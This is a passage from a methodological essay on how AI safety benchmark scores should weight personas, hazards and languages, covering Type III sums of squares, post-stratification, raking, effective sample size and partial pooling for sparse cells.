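which is large only when both hazards have many prompts from that persona. For hate and child sexual exploitation, this puts 22% of the weight on typical users and 78% on malicious ones.

A Type III analysis measures what hazard adds to a model that already contains persona and the interaction. If every cell has data, it compares the equal-weight scores and matches Yates's weighted squares of means. SAS's developers asserted this in 1976 and textbooks repeated it, but LaMotte could find no published proof and gave one in *A Formula for Type III Sums of Squares* (2018).

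The table shows the three comparisons for the two examples above. Each figure is the hate score minus the child sexual exploitation score, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Same rates in both hazards | Hate safer for malicious users only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Type I, hazard first (pooled) | +0.97 | 0.00 |
| Type II | 0.00 | −0.78 |
| Type III (equal-weight) | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Types II and III both remove confounding by composition. They disagree in the second column because the interaction gives them two different gaps to average. Type I is wrong in opposite ways, finding a difference where there is none and missing one that exists. (The figures describe averages of rates. An analyst would usually fit a model designed for yes-or-no outcomes, but would face the same choice of comparison.)

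Smith and Cribbie use simulated data on gambling, classified by sex and athletic history (current athlete, former athlete or neither). Former athletes gamble the most, and they make up 6 of the 13 men but only 3 of the 11 women. The sum of squares for sex is 11.0 if sex enters the model first, because it then includes part of the effect of athletic history. It is 4.1 with Type II and 3.9 with Type III. The effect is clear in all three tests, so the choice mainly changes its apparent size.

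When the interaction is strong, the choice of weights can even change which level scores higher. LibreTexts compares two levels of a factor, b1 and b2. The cell means are 7 and 9 for b1, from samples of 4 and 8, and 14 and 2 for b2, from samples of 12 and 8. With equal weights, both levels average 8. Pooling the samples gives b2 the higher mean, 9.2 to 8.3. LibreTexts calls the pooled comparison Type II, but its weights are those of a Type I analysis in which this factor comes first. The Type II formula gives weights of 3 and 4 to the differences between b1 and b2 at the two levels of the other factor, which makes b2 1 point lower.

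### The dispute over Type III

_Essential Properties of Type III* Methods_ (LaMotte, 2024) cites a comparison from 1973, before Type III appeared, in which four programs produced different results from the same unbalanced data. None of the programs clearly defined the effects it was testing. Type III seemed to solve these problems, and several major packages made it their default.

Defenders of Type III analysis start from the reasonable premise that a hypothesis about the world should not change because an experimenter happened to collect more data in one cell. When there is an interaction, Type I and Type II hypotheses depend on the cell counts, but Type III hypotheses do not. According to TIBCO's software manual page *GLM Hypothesis Testing*, a Type III analysis tests the same hypothesis it would test if the cells were equal in size, provided every cell has at least one observation.

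Their other premise is that researchers can rarely be sure an interaction is absent, because a test may miss one when the sample is too small. Smith and Cribbie attribute this argument to Howell and McConaughy (1982), who consider Type III the safer choice because its hypothesis stays meaningful even if an undetected interaction exists. LibreTexts also cites Maxwell and Delaney's warning that testing for an interaction and dropping it when the result is not significant can produce false findings about the main effects.

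From these premises, the defenders conclude that researchers should compare equal-weight means. TIBCO's *Sums of Squares*, from the same manual, guesses that this is what researchers want in 99% of applications. The conclusion requires a further premise, which the critics deny, that the equal-weight average is itself worth knowing. Any fixed weights would satisfy the first premise, including 90% typical and 10% malicious. LaMotte adds that independence from the cell counts was not a new advantage, because standard methods could already test any hypothesis that an analyst wrote down without reference to the counts.

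John Nelder's objection rests on the principle of marginality. If a model contains an interaction between two factors, their main effects are part of the same structure, so it is a mistake to test whether one of those effects is zero while keeping the interaction. Smith and Cribbie report that Nelder and Lane (1995) found no weighted average particularly interesting in that case, whether or not the weights were equal. On this view, an analyst who finds an interaction should describe it.

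Venables (1998), in *Exegeses on Linear Models*, shows the problem in a simpler setting, a curve that relates the hardness of timber to its density. When he measures density from zero, the linear coefficient is 9 with a standard error of 15, so it looks unnecessary. When he measures density from its median, the coefficient is 52 with a standard error of 2.6. The curve is the same in both cases, but the coefficient is its slope at zero density in the first and at the median density in the second. Asking whether the linear term is zero therefore makes little sense when the curve has a quadratic term.

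The same thing happens to a hazard effect when there is an interaction. If a fraction m of prompts comes from malicious users, the difference between two hazards is

D(m) = (1 − m) d_T + m d_M.

Without an interaction, D is the same for every m, so there is a single hazard effect to test. An interaction makes D depend on m. Suppose hate is one point worse than another hazard for typical users and one point better for malicious users. D then runs from +1 to −1 and is zero at m = 1/2, the value a Type III test uses. The test would find no effect of hazard, although the two hazards differ by one point for both types of user.

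The critics conclude that Type III is never the best choice, because the hypothesis it tests is of no interest if there is an interaction, and Type II tests the same hypothesis with greater power (a better chance of detecting a real effect) if there is none. The loss of power can be large. Smith and Cribbie describe an example by Gallo (2000) of a clinical trial at four centres, one of them a third the size of the others. The Type III test had more power when Gallo left out the small centre altogether, because that centre added more noise than information. In v0.5, a Type III comparison of hate with child sexual exploitation has about 1.45 times the variance of a Type II comparison, under the same simplifying assumptions as before.

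Smith and Cribbie side with the critics and recommend Type II for routine use. They reason that if the sample shows no interaction, there is probably none, or only a small one. If the sample did miss a large interaction, which is unlikely, the main effects would be of doubtful value anyway. This is sensible advice for testing whether a factor matters, but it is weaker when interactions are small, where they concede that neither method is always more powerful. In simulations by Lewsey and Gardiner (2001), Type II had more power on average but was also more sensitive to the pattern of cell sizes.

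Venables later argued that the whole vocabulary was a mistake. In the mailing-list post *Type III sums of squares*, Venables (2001) points out that there is really only one type, because every sum of squares compares a smaller model with a larger one. In *a kinder view of Type III SS*, Venables (2008) says the real question is interpretation. This seems right. An analyst who states which average of which cells they are comparing does not need the type numbers.

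### What this means for a published grade

A company that buys a chatbot wants to know how often the product will respond unsafely and how bad those responses will be, not whether hazard has an effect after controlling for persona. A category grade is therefore not a test of a main effect, but the arguments on both sides of the dispute are still relevant to it.

Under the defenders' first premise, a pooled grade is justified only if the counts represent a real population. For example, in v0.5, Vidgen and colleagues grade a category "Moderate-High" risk if the model's unsafe rate is two to four times the reference model's, and "High" if it is at least four times. Suppose that in every category, the reference model is unsafe on 1% of prompts from either persona, and another model is unsafe on 1% of typical-user prompts and 5% of malicious ones. Pooling gives the second model a rate 4.9 times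 the reference for hate (High) and 3.6 times for child sexual exploitation (Moderate-High), only because the hate category has a larger share of malicious prompts.

If MLCommons had not multiplied the hate prompts by inserting names of protected groups, the hate row would also have shown 3.6 times the reference and a grade of Moderate-High. Violent crimes also reaches High, at 4.4 times the reference, and would fall to about 3.7 times without the names of terrorist groups and actors. The other four categories with malicious users are Moderate-High either way. The model's overall grade is its worst category grade, so the inserted names alone could move it from Moderate-High to High. With equal weights, the ratio is 3.0 in all six categories, with or without the names.

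Comparing a model with a reference model removes this problem when the model's rate is the same multiple of the reference's for both personas, because the weights then cancel and the ratio is the same in every row. The problem returns when the model's relative weakness is mostly with one kind of user, which is when a buyer would most want to know about that weakness.

The critics would reject both grades in the example and grade each persona separately. The model would get a Moderate for typical users, where it is no worse than the reference, and a High for malicious users, where it is five times worse. Separate grades are more useful than any average because a company with a public chatbot would worry about the second grade, while a company with a small internal tool might reasonably care more about the first. They also fit Vidgen and colleagues' requirement for their own grading system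 that companies building on a model should be able to break its scores down further. Vidgen and colleagues expected later versions to need a rule for combining several tests per persona.

An average over an interaction can still be meaningful in a grade, despite the critics' argument. If 10% of a product's prompts on some hazard come from malicious users, the target-weighted score with that weight estimates the share of all prompts on that hazard that will get an unsafe response, whatever the interaction, provided the prompts in each cell resemble the real ones. When two hazards differ by the same amount for every persona, any fixed weights give the same difference between their scores. With an interaction, that difference varies by persona, so the choice of weights partly determines which hazard looks worse, and a grade that doesn't state its weights is incomplete.

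The best practice is therefore to publish each cell's rate and count, and to add a fixed-weight score and its weights for readers who need a single number. Publishing the cell rates also easily settles most disagreements about weights, because readers can apply their own.

### Are equal weights neutral?

Equal weights and pooled scores both rest on an assumption about how much each persona should count. Equal weights might be defended as the neutral choice when there are no data on who uses chatbots, because they favour no persona. The pooled score could be defended on the similar ground that nobody chose its weights deliberately, but neither defence removes the assumption.

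Weighting two personas equally amounts to assuming that half of the prompts on every hazard come from malicious users. Under that assumption, the model in the first example is unsafe 2.5% of the time. If one prompt in a hundred came from a malicious user, the rate would be 1.03%. A regulator who cares mainly about misuse may have good reasons to give malicious users half the weight or more, but should be ready to justify those weights as a priority rather than an estimate of how often malicious users send prompts.

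Equal weights remove the effect of prompt counts on the score, but the score still depends on how the benchmark defines its categories. Suppose the benchmark splits its malicious persona into users who want to hurt a particular person and users who want to hurt anyone, and the model is unsafe on 4% of prompts from each. Malicious users now make up two of three personas, and the equal-weight score rises from 2.5% to 3.0%, though the model and the prompts are unchanged. In v0.5, eleven of the thirteen interaction types concern activities and two concern viewpoints. Weighting the types equally gives viewpoints 15% of the score, while weighting the two broader classes equally gives them 50%.

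That dependence is a smaller problem than dependence on prompt counts, because a list of personas is short, public and open to argument, while prompt counts can change whenever someone adds a template. Equal weights are a reasonable default when there is no better information, though they are not evidence about how people use a product. They also make the hazards comparable with one another, except for suicide and self-harm in v0.5, which has no malicious user persona.

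A balanced design also assumes a particular mix of users. AILuminate's cells are nearly even, so its pooled and equal-weight scores are nearly the same. Both estimate the result for a population that is half naive and half knowledgeable, whatever the mix among real users.

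## Reweighting a benchmark to a stated target

After a benchmark has run, researchers can still change how much each prompt counts, even though the number of prompts in each cell is fixed. Pollsters do the same when a sample has too many pensioners and too few students, by giving each student's answer a larger weight. Weighting a benchmark's prompts to match the stated target gives the target-weighted score.

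### Post-stratification

The usual method is post-stratification, which means weighting by cell after the data are in. The analyst first chooses a target distribution, a set of weights w_c that sum to one and describe the prompts the score should represent. The next step is to estimate the rate in each cell from that cell's responses alone. The score is then the weighted average of those estimates:

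T = Σ w_c p̂_c.

This is the same as giving every prompt in cell c the weight N w_c / n_c. For the hate row of v0.5 and a target in which 90% of prompts come from typical users, each of the 720 typical-user prompts gets a weight of 34 and each of the 26,530 malicious ones gets 0.10, so a typical-user prompt counts about 330 times as much as a malicious one. For the earlier invented model, unsafe on 1% of typical-user prompts and 4% of malicious ones, these weights lower the hate score from 3.9% to 1.3%.

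Vidgen and colleagues used the same method, without naming it, to assess their evaluator, LlamaGuard. It agreed with human annotators on 70.4% of the responses the annotators checked. But it had flagged half of those responses as unsafe, compared with only 4.8% of all responses. They therefore weighted its accuracy on unflagged responses (86.7%) by 95.2% and its accuracy on flagged ones (54.2%) by 4.8%. They report a weighted accuracy of 85.6%, although these figures give 85.1%.

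The annotators judged 54.2% of the flagged responses and 13.3% of the unflagged ones unsafe. With the same weights, these rates imply that about 15% of all responses were unsafe, three times the evaluator's figure. This estimate is rough because weighting by flag alone doesn't correct the sample's mix of hazards. The sample included up to ten flagged responses from each combination of hazard and model, matched with the same number of unflagged ones, so hate made up about a fifth of the sample but 63% of the benchmark. Post-stratification corrects the mix of cells, but it assumes that the prompts inside each cell resemble those in the target.

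### Raking

The full target distribution is often unknown. A company may know what share of its prompts are in Hindi and estimate what share come from malicious users, without knowing what share are both. Raking, which W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan introduced in 1940 for work on the US census, needs only these separate shares, called margins.

Raking starts from the benchmark's own counts. The analyst scales the rows to match the target shares for one factor, then scales the columns to match the target shares for the other. Scaling the columns usually changes the row shares, so the analyst repeats both steps until both sets of shares match their targets.

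Suppose that 20% of a product's prompts are in Hindi and 10% come from malicious users. The table shows two invented benchmarks of 1,000 prompts each, raked to those margins. The even benchmark has 250 prompts in every cell. The uneven one has 400 typical and 100 malicious prompts in English, and 100 typical and 400 malicious prompts in Hindi.

| Cell | Unsafe rate | Weight from even benchmark | Weight from uneven benchmark |
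|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English, typical user | 1% | 72.0% | 77.3% |
| English, malicious user | 4% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Hindi, typical user | 2% | 18.0% | 12.7% |
| Hindi, malicious user | 20% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Raked score | | 1.8% | 2.6% |

The model, the cell rates and the target margins are the same in both columns, yet the scores differ by almost half. Raking preserves the association between the factors in the starting table, as measured by the odds ratio. Most of the malicious prompts in the uneven benchmark are in Hindi, and raking carries that pattern into the weights. The benchmark's original prompt counts therefore still affect the score, which reweighting was supposed to prevent.

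The margins alone cannot determine which column is right. Let x be the share of all prompts that are both Hindi and malicious. The margins allow any x from 0 to 10%, and the score is

T = 1.5% + x (1 − 4 − 2 + 20) = 1.5% + 15x,

which runs from 1.5% to 3.0%. The bracket is the interaction between language and persona, measured in percentage points. If the rate for malicious Hindi prompts were 5% instead of 20%, the bracket would be zero and the score would be 1.5% for every x. Raking is therefore safe when the factors barely interact on that scale. If they do interact, the analyst needs some evidence about the combinations, or should report the whole range.

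### Cells that cannot be reweighted

Post-stratification and raking both require data in every cell that has a positive target weight. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) applies the same condition to sampling, so an evaluator must have some chance of drawing from every group that counts towards the target. With post-stratification, a violation is obvious because the formula includes a p̂_c that can't be calculated.

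Raking can hide empty cells. Scaling an empty cell leaves it empty, so the other cells absorb its share and the margins may still match the target. In v0.5, vulnerable users appear only under suicide and self-harm. If an analyst raked the benchmark to a target with 5% vulnerable users and 10% self-harm prompts, the output would look normal, but every vulnerable user in the weighted data would be asking about self-harm, and no malicious user would. If the target had 10% vulnerable users and 5% self-harm prompts, no weights could satisfy both margins, and raking would alternate between matching one and matching the other without ever converging.

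An analyst can also drop the empty cell and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. That gives a valid score for a narrower target, which the analyst should state.

### The price in precision

Reweighting makes some prompts count for more than others, so the score depends heavily on fewer responses. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, the effective sample size. If v_i is the weight of prompt i, it is

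n_eff = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i² = 1 / Σ (w_c² / n_c).

Suppose one cell has 900 prompts and another has 100, and the target gives each cell half the weight. Each prompt then gets a weight of 0.556 in the large cell and 5 in the small one. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so n_eff is 1,000,000/2,778, or 360. The 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. With equal target weights, the formula for n_eff is the same as Yates's W_h, which is why the hate row of v0.5 had a W of about 2,800.

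A target with 90% typical users reduces the hate row's effective sample size more, to 889 out of 27,250, because it puts most of the weight on the small cell. Child sexual exploitation has the same 720 typical-user prompts but one-twentieth as many malicious ones, and its effective sample size is 883. The 25,200 additional malicious prompts in the hate row therefore add only about six to the effective sample size. If all the prompts are independent, the standard error rises from 0.12 percentage points for the pooled score to 0.33 for the reweighted one. The shared fragments make the true errors larger.

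Kish's formula assumes that responses vary equally in every cell. For unsafe rates, the variance of the reweighted score is

Var(T) = Σ w_c² p_c (1 − p_c) / n_c,

so a thin cell does more damage if its rate is high. In the example with 900 and 100 prompts, suppose the rates are 1% and 4%. If the small cell has the 4% rate, the data are worth about 245 prompts from an evenly split sample. If it has the 1% rate, they are worth about 680. Kish's figure of 360 is a reasonable guide before the results are in, and the variance formula is better afterwards.

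Authors who know the target in advance can avoid most of this loss. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the best allocation makes n_c proportional to w_c times the standard deviation of responses in the cell, if all prompts cost the same. For the hate example, about 82% of the prompts should come from typical users, and with that allocation about 1,070 prompts would give the same precision as the 27,250 in v0.5.

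Allocating prompts in proportion to the target weights alone is simpler, but it can produce a higher variance than equal allocation. In a simulation by Hait with four groups and 400 paired comparisons, the variance was 0.00102 with proportional allocation, 0.00096 with equal allocation, and 0.00087 with Neyman's rule. The group with the largest weight was also the most predictable, so it needed fewer observations than proportional allocation gave it.

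Keeping the choice of target open also requires more comparisons. Hait simulated an evaluator who keeps testing two systems until one is clearly better. With a single target fixed in advance, the median test took about 1,000 comparisons. When the evaluator also maintained a valid interval for every group, so that readers could apply other weights later, the best design took about 4,500. The method for combining the intervals was deliberately conservative, so the gap is larger than it needs to be, but anyone who promises reliable rates for every cell should still plan for more prompts.

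### Where the weights come from

Usage logs are the natural source of a target for a company that wants to know how often its own product will respond unsafely. They can show which languages people use and, with some labelling effort, which subjects they raise. Personas are harder to identify because, as Vidgen and colleagues concede, a prompt alone doesn't always reveal the user's intent, and few people are purely malicious or purely vulnerable. A company may therefore have good estimates of how often each language and topic occurs, but only a guess for each persona and no estimates for combinations of the three.

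Logs from one product are also a poor guide to how people use another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026), which presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 relabelled benchmarks, compares two sources that are both meant to reflect real use. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, a site where people put their own questions to competing models, but more than half of those in MixEval, a benchmark whose designers matched its questions to real users' queries. An evaluator's weights would therefore be very different depending on which source they took to represent what users ask.

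There is even less evidence for harmful prompts. Vidgen and colleagues had no reliable data on AI harms, and they also cite the lack of evidence as an obstacle to setting fixed thresholds for their grades. Logs can help only partly, because they record requests but not what people did with the answers. They may also undercount the requests a model refuses, if users learn to stop making them.

Without good data, an evaluator can still choose weights for other reasons. Equal coverage suits a benchmark meant to check every item on a list. A regulator might give child sexual exploitation a third of the score because preventing it is a legal priority.

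When several targets are defensible, the simplest approach is to compute the score under each. Because the score is linear in the weights, any blend of these targets gives a score between the lowest and highest of those results. For example, if the candidate targets are 1%, 10% and 50% malicious users, a target of 30% can't widen the range of scores.

### Frequency and severity

A frequency weight describes how often a kind of prompt occurs. A severity weight describes how bad an unsafe response would be. People sometimes fold both into one set of "importance" weights, but the resulting number then has no clear meaning. With frequency weights, the score is a probability. Adding a severity s_c for each cell turns it into expected harm per prompt,

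H = Σ w_c p_c s_c,

in whatever units s_c uses.

Suppose 99% of harmful requests concern fraud and 1% concern weapons, and a model responds unsafely to 2% of the fraud requests and 1% of the weapons requests. The overall unsafe rate is 1.99%, nearly all of it from fraud. If an unsafe response about weapons is 100 times as harmful as one about fraud, weapons account for 34% of the expected harm. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, they account for 83%. Nobody can measure that ratio well, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Severity also depends on the response. A working recipe for a nerve agent is more harmful than a vague answer about one, but both would count as unsafe.

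Vidgen and colleagues suggest that grade thresholds could also reflect severity. The thresholds would probably have to differ between hazards, they note, because some, such as the creation of child abuse material, carry an extremely high risk of harm. Setting stricter thresholds for those hazards leaves the percentages unchanged, so readers can still interpret them as rates and use them even if they disagree about severity.

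Severity weights may also have little effect if they cover a narrow range. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about building rules. The paper gives errors a weight of 3 if they concern life safety, 2 if they concern compliance and 1 otherwise. Across 97 runs, the weights raised the error rate by an average of half a percentage point, a relative change of about 4%. The largest possible relative change was about 17%. In 87 of the 95 runs with item-level records, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. This is weak evidence about harm benchmarks, where the severities of fraud and weapons might differ by a factor of hundreds.

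### What reweighting did to published results

Reweighting can repair a benchmark that has lost prompts unevenly. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's performance depends on how its users write. They had two language models rewrite the prompts of three capability benchmarks in the voices of 1,200 invented personas, and tested ten models on the results. One of the rewriting models refused to rewrite 21% of the prompts in CosmosQA, a test of common sense, and 10% of those in DS-1000, a test of programming. An automatic check also removed rewrites that had lost information needed to answer the question.

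Easy prompts were more likely to survive, which would have inflated the scores. Truong and colleagues therefore corrected the scores by post-stratification. They sorted the original prompts into ten groups by difficulty, measured by the ten models' average performance, and gave each group the weight it had in the original benchmark. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. Its true score is 65%. If 95% of the easy rewrites survive but only 60% of the hard ones do, the unweighted score is 71%. Post-stratification brings it back to 65%, provided the surviving prompts in each group are as hard as the lost ones.

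The average over personas, by contrast, was a pooled score, which weighted each persona by the number of its prompts that survived. Personas that were easy to imitate therefore counted for more. The effect was probably small in the programming test, where no persona had more than half of its prompts refused. Still, the weights come from the rewriting process and don't represent any population of users.

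Scores depended on the choice of personas. For example, Qwen-3-32b's accuracy on the programming questions was 18% with the best-performing quarter of personas and 12% with the worst. The order of the ten models was fairly stable, with most moving by one or two places, but Truong and colleagues had deliberately chosen models of very different ability. When they placed the models on the crowded DS-1000 leaderboard, changing the mix of personas moved them anywhere from 19 places down to 14 places up. That simulation held every other model's score fixed. The real movements would probably be smaller, because personas that lowered one model's score tended to lower the others' too (the correlation was 0.44 on this test).

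*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports larger effects on model order. It covers fifteen open-weight models tested on 32,954 English questions labeled by subject. Of the 105 possible model pairs, 31 (29.5%) changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Some of these reversals must involve models with scores so close that chance could have swapped them. But models with similar overall scores often differed substantially by subject. Among pairs within five points of each other overall, the median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, while the median of the pairs' average differences by subject was 4.70 points.

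Comparing two subjects is an extreme form of reweighting, because each target gives the other subject no weight. The same work also drew 1,000-question tests using four more realistic mixes, 100 times each: at random, stratified by subject, in the proportions of MixEval, and in those of Chatbot Arena. A model's average accuracy varied across the four mixes by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. The distribution of a model's ranks differed significantly in 48 of the 90 English comparisons (fifteen models and six pairs of mixes). But with 100 repetitions, even a shift of a fraction of a place can be significant, so the changes in accuracy are more informative.

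Hait reweighted results from MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, to three targets and found that fifteen models ranked in the same order under each. The models had answered the questions under 100 prompt templates. The targets were equal weight for each subject, weight in proportion to its number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The leading model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 0.797, 0.796 and 0.776 respectively.

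The three targets were close together, as Hait warns. If the doubling started from equal weights, it raised the share of the 23 subjects only from 40% to 58%. The leader beat the runner-up in all 57 subjects, so no weights could have reversed their order. The result is consistent with the reversals in BenchHub, which came from a much larger change in weights and from models with more varied strengths.

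### From capability scores to harm rates

These three studies measured correct answers. Their methods apply unchanged to unsafe responses, but their effect sizes do not. Reweighting changes a score by at most the share of weight that moves between cells, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest cell rates. For the MMLU leader, about 17% of the weight moved to subjects where its accuracy was about 12 points lower, which lowered its score of 80 by 2.1 points. In the hate example, 87% of the weight moved between personas whose rates differ by 3 points, which lowered the unsafe rate by 2.6 points, or two-thirds. The two changes are similar in points, but the second is a large enough proportion of the original rate to change a grade that depends on ratios.

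Model rankings may also be less stable on harm benchmarks than on capability benchmarks. A hard mathematics question is hard for most models, but each developer decides what its own models should refuse. One company may be strict about weapons and lax about hate, while another does the opposite. This is a plausible guess that the capability studies cannot test.

At least one published paper has reweighted safety results in this way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats a model's failure rate in each harm category as a conditional probability and weights it by how common that category is in real use. The reasoning is that a 1% failure rate affects far more people in a common category than in a rare one. The weighting changed the apparent size of the risks but not the ranking of the models. That result partly depends on which models were compared, because prevalence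 weights can change a ranking. Suppose one model fails on 1% of fraud prompts and 5% of hate prompts, and another fails on 2% of each. The second is safer if the two categories are equally common, but the first is safer if 90% of prompts concern fraud.

The loss of precision matters more for harm rates than for accuracy. With an effective sample of 360 prompts, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.3 points, about 3% of the score. An unsafe rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.5 points, about half the rate, because 360 prompts would produce only three or four unsafe responses.

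## Cells with too few prompts

An average over many cells can be fairly precise even when every cell is small, but the rate for a single cell, such as weapons prompts in Hindi from a malicious user, is harder to estimate. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per cell, and ten responses give very little information about a rate.

### What a perfect result can rule out

Suppose a model gives no unsafe responses to the prompts in a cell. If the cell rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of that result with n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

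upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model gives no unsafe responses to ten prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its unsafe response rate is 26%, so it could still respond unsafely one time in four. For larger cells with no unsafe responses, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of prompts.

| Prompts in the cell | Upper limit after no unsafe responses | Chance of no unsafe responses if the true rate is 1% |
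|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

A single failure doesn't help much either. With one unsafe response in ten, the exact 90% interval runs from 0.5% to 39%.

Even a whole hazard category can have too few prompts to support the claims people make about it. In v0.5, Vidgen and colleagues give their best grade, Low risk, to a model that responds unsafely to at most 0.1% of a category's prompts. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent prompts with no unsafe responses. Only the hate and violent crimes categories have that many, so in the other five, even a result with no unsafe responses can't show with that confidence that the model's rate on similar prompts is 0.1% or lower.

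Each added factor leaves far fewer prompts in each cell. AILuminate has 12,000 prompts across 12 hazards and two personas, or about 500 per cell. Adding ten styles and four languages would make 12 × 2 × 10 × 4 = 960 cells, with only 12 or 13 prompts in each. Putting 100 prompts in every cell would take 96,000 prompts, and 1,000 per cell would take 960,000.

A table with so few prompts per cell would also produce false alarms. If a model's true rate of unsafe responses were 1% in every cell, about 850 of the 960 cells would have no unsafe responses, while about six would have two or more by chance, a raw rate of at least 15%. Sorting the cells by raw rate would make those six look like weak points, even though the model's true rate is the same in every cell.

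These limits treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on that population "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy". For v0.5, Vidgen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.01, which makes replies almost repeatable, so ten safe responses establish the rate for those ten prompts almost exactly. The rate for other prompts of the same kind, which usually matter more to a buyer or a regulator, is much less certain.

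### Prompts that share a source

The limits also assume that responses are independent, but responses to prompts built from the same fragment are not, because a model that refuses one wording of a request will usually refuse most of the others. In v0.5, the malicious user's 26,530 hate prompts come from 65 fragments, and the typical user's 720 come from 35.

The loss of information is easy to derive. Suppose a cell has k fragments with m prompts each, so that n = km. Let v be the variance of a single response and r the correlation between responses to two prompts from the same fragment, and assume that different fragments are uncorrelated. The total for one fragment then has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of rv each:

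mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv[1 + (m − 1)r].

Adding up the k fragments and dividing by n² gives the variance of the cell's estimated rate,

(v/n)[1 + (m − 1)r].

If the responses were independent, the variance would be v/n, so the bracket is the factor by which clustering inflates it. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which clustering reduces just as unequal weights do.

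We assume that r = 0.1. If 4% of a cell's responses are unsafe, then after one unsafe response, another prompt from the same fragment has a 13.6% chance of producing one too. The malicious cell has about 408 prompts per fragment, so its design effect is about 42 and its effective size is about 640. The typical cell has about 21 prompts per fragment, which gives a design effect of 3 and an effective size of about 240. The malicious cell therefore has 37 times as many prompts as the typical cell but less than three times the effective size.

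| Assumed r | Effective size, malicious user | Effective size, typical user | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 26,530 | 720 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 5,230 | 600 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 640 | 240 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 67 | 1.9 |

As m grows, the effective size approaches k/r, which is 650 for the malicious cell when r is 0.1. The cell is already at 98% of that limit, so more rewordings of the same fragments would add almost nothing. Ten new fragments could raise the limit by 100.

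The calculation assumes that every fragment produces the same number of prompts, but activity fragments produce far more hate prompts than viewpoints do. Replacing m with the average fragment size, weighted by prompts, lowers the two effective sizes to about 500 and 230. Prompts from different fragments may also share a template or name the same protected group, which would reduce the information further.

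Clustering also makes the reweighted scores less precise. Under the earlier assumptions, the hate score with 90% typical users was as precise as a score from 889 independent prompts. With r = 0.1 and equal fragments, it is as precise as a score from about 300.

Nobody can calculate the true r from the published v0.5 results, because Vidgen and colleagues withheld the responses, some of which could help people cause harm. But anyone can estimate it by running a model on the public prompts. It probably differs between hazards, and capability tests provide some evidence for such differences. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, compares two tasks on which a group of language models had the same average score, about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question but varied a lot between questions. They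 were less consistent on each question about logical fallacies, and varied less between questions. Repeated answers to a question are therefore more strongly correlated for the word problems.

Running each prompt several times doesn't make up for having too few prompts in a cell. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is on those prompts, but at a temperature near zero the replies are nearly identical.

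### Borrowing from other cells

If a cell has 2 unsafe responses in 5, its own data give an estimated unsafe response rate of 40%, with an exact 95% interval from 5% to 85%. An evaluator could instead ignore the cell's data and use the average of all cells. Partial pooling combines the two estimates, giving the cell's own data more weight as the cell gets larger.

The simplest version is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that cell rates vary around a common mean μ according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Given its rate, each cell then produces a binomial number of unsafe responses, like heads from a biased coin. The beta distribution is the prior, meaning that it describes what the evaluator expects of a cell before seeing its responses. Its strength s can be expressed as a number of prompts. After y unsafe responses to n prompts, the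 estimate is

(y + sμ)/(n + s) = [n/(n + s)] × (y/n) + [s/(n + s)] × μ.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 4% and the weight of 50 prompts. If a cell has 2 unsafe responses in 5, the estimate is (2 + 2)/(5 + 50), or 7.3%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 15%. This is far below the raw rate of 40% because the prior has ten times the weight of the cell's five prompts. With 200 unsafe responses in 500, the raw rate is still 40%, but the estimate is 36.7% because the cell now has ten times the weight of the prior.

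The prior implies this large reduction from 40% to 7.3%. If cell rates followed the prior, about 2% of cells with five prompts would have two or more unsafe responses. A table of 960 such cells would contain about 19 of these, and most of them would have true rates far below 40%.

An evaluator can estimate μ and s from the benchmark itself by checking how much the raw rates vary beyond what chance would produce. Under the beta-binomial model, the variance of the raw rates is

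[μ(1 − μ)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)/(s + 1)].

The same design effect applies here, with cells in place of fragments and a correlation of 1/(s + 1). A prior worth 50 prompts implies a correlation of only 0.02. With 12 or 13 prompts per cell, that correlation makes the variance of the raw rates about 23% larger than chance alone would. An evaluator could detect that difference with 960 cells but not reliably with 24. Partial pooling therefore works best for large tables with few prompts per cell, because the individual rates are least reliable there but there are many of them to learn from.

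### Using the pattern of the table

The beta-binomial model pulls every cell towards the same average, although a benchmark's factors often give good reasons to expect a higher rate in some cells. A hierarchical logistic model uses those factors. It works with log-odds, written logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], and adds a term for each level:

logit(p) = overall + hazard + persona + style + language + interactions.

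The terms of each kind, such as the ten style terms, have a normal distribution with its own standard deviation, which the model estimates partly from the data. The less the styles differ, the smaller this standard deviation is and the more the model pulls the style terms towards zero. The interaction terms work the same way and let a cell depart from the pattern of its row and column.

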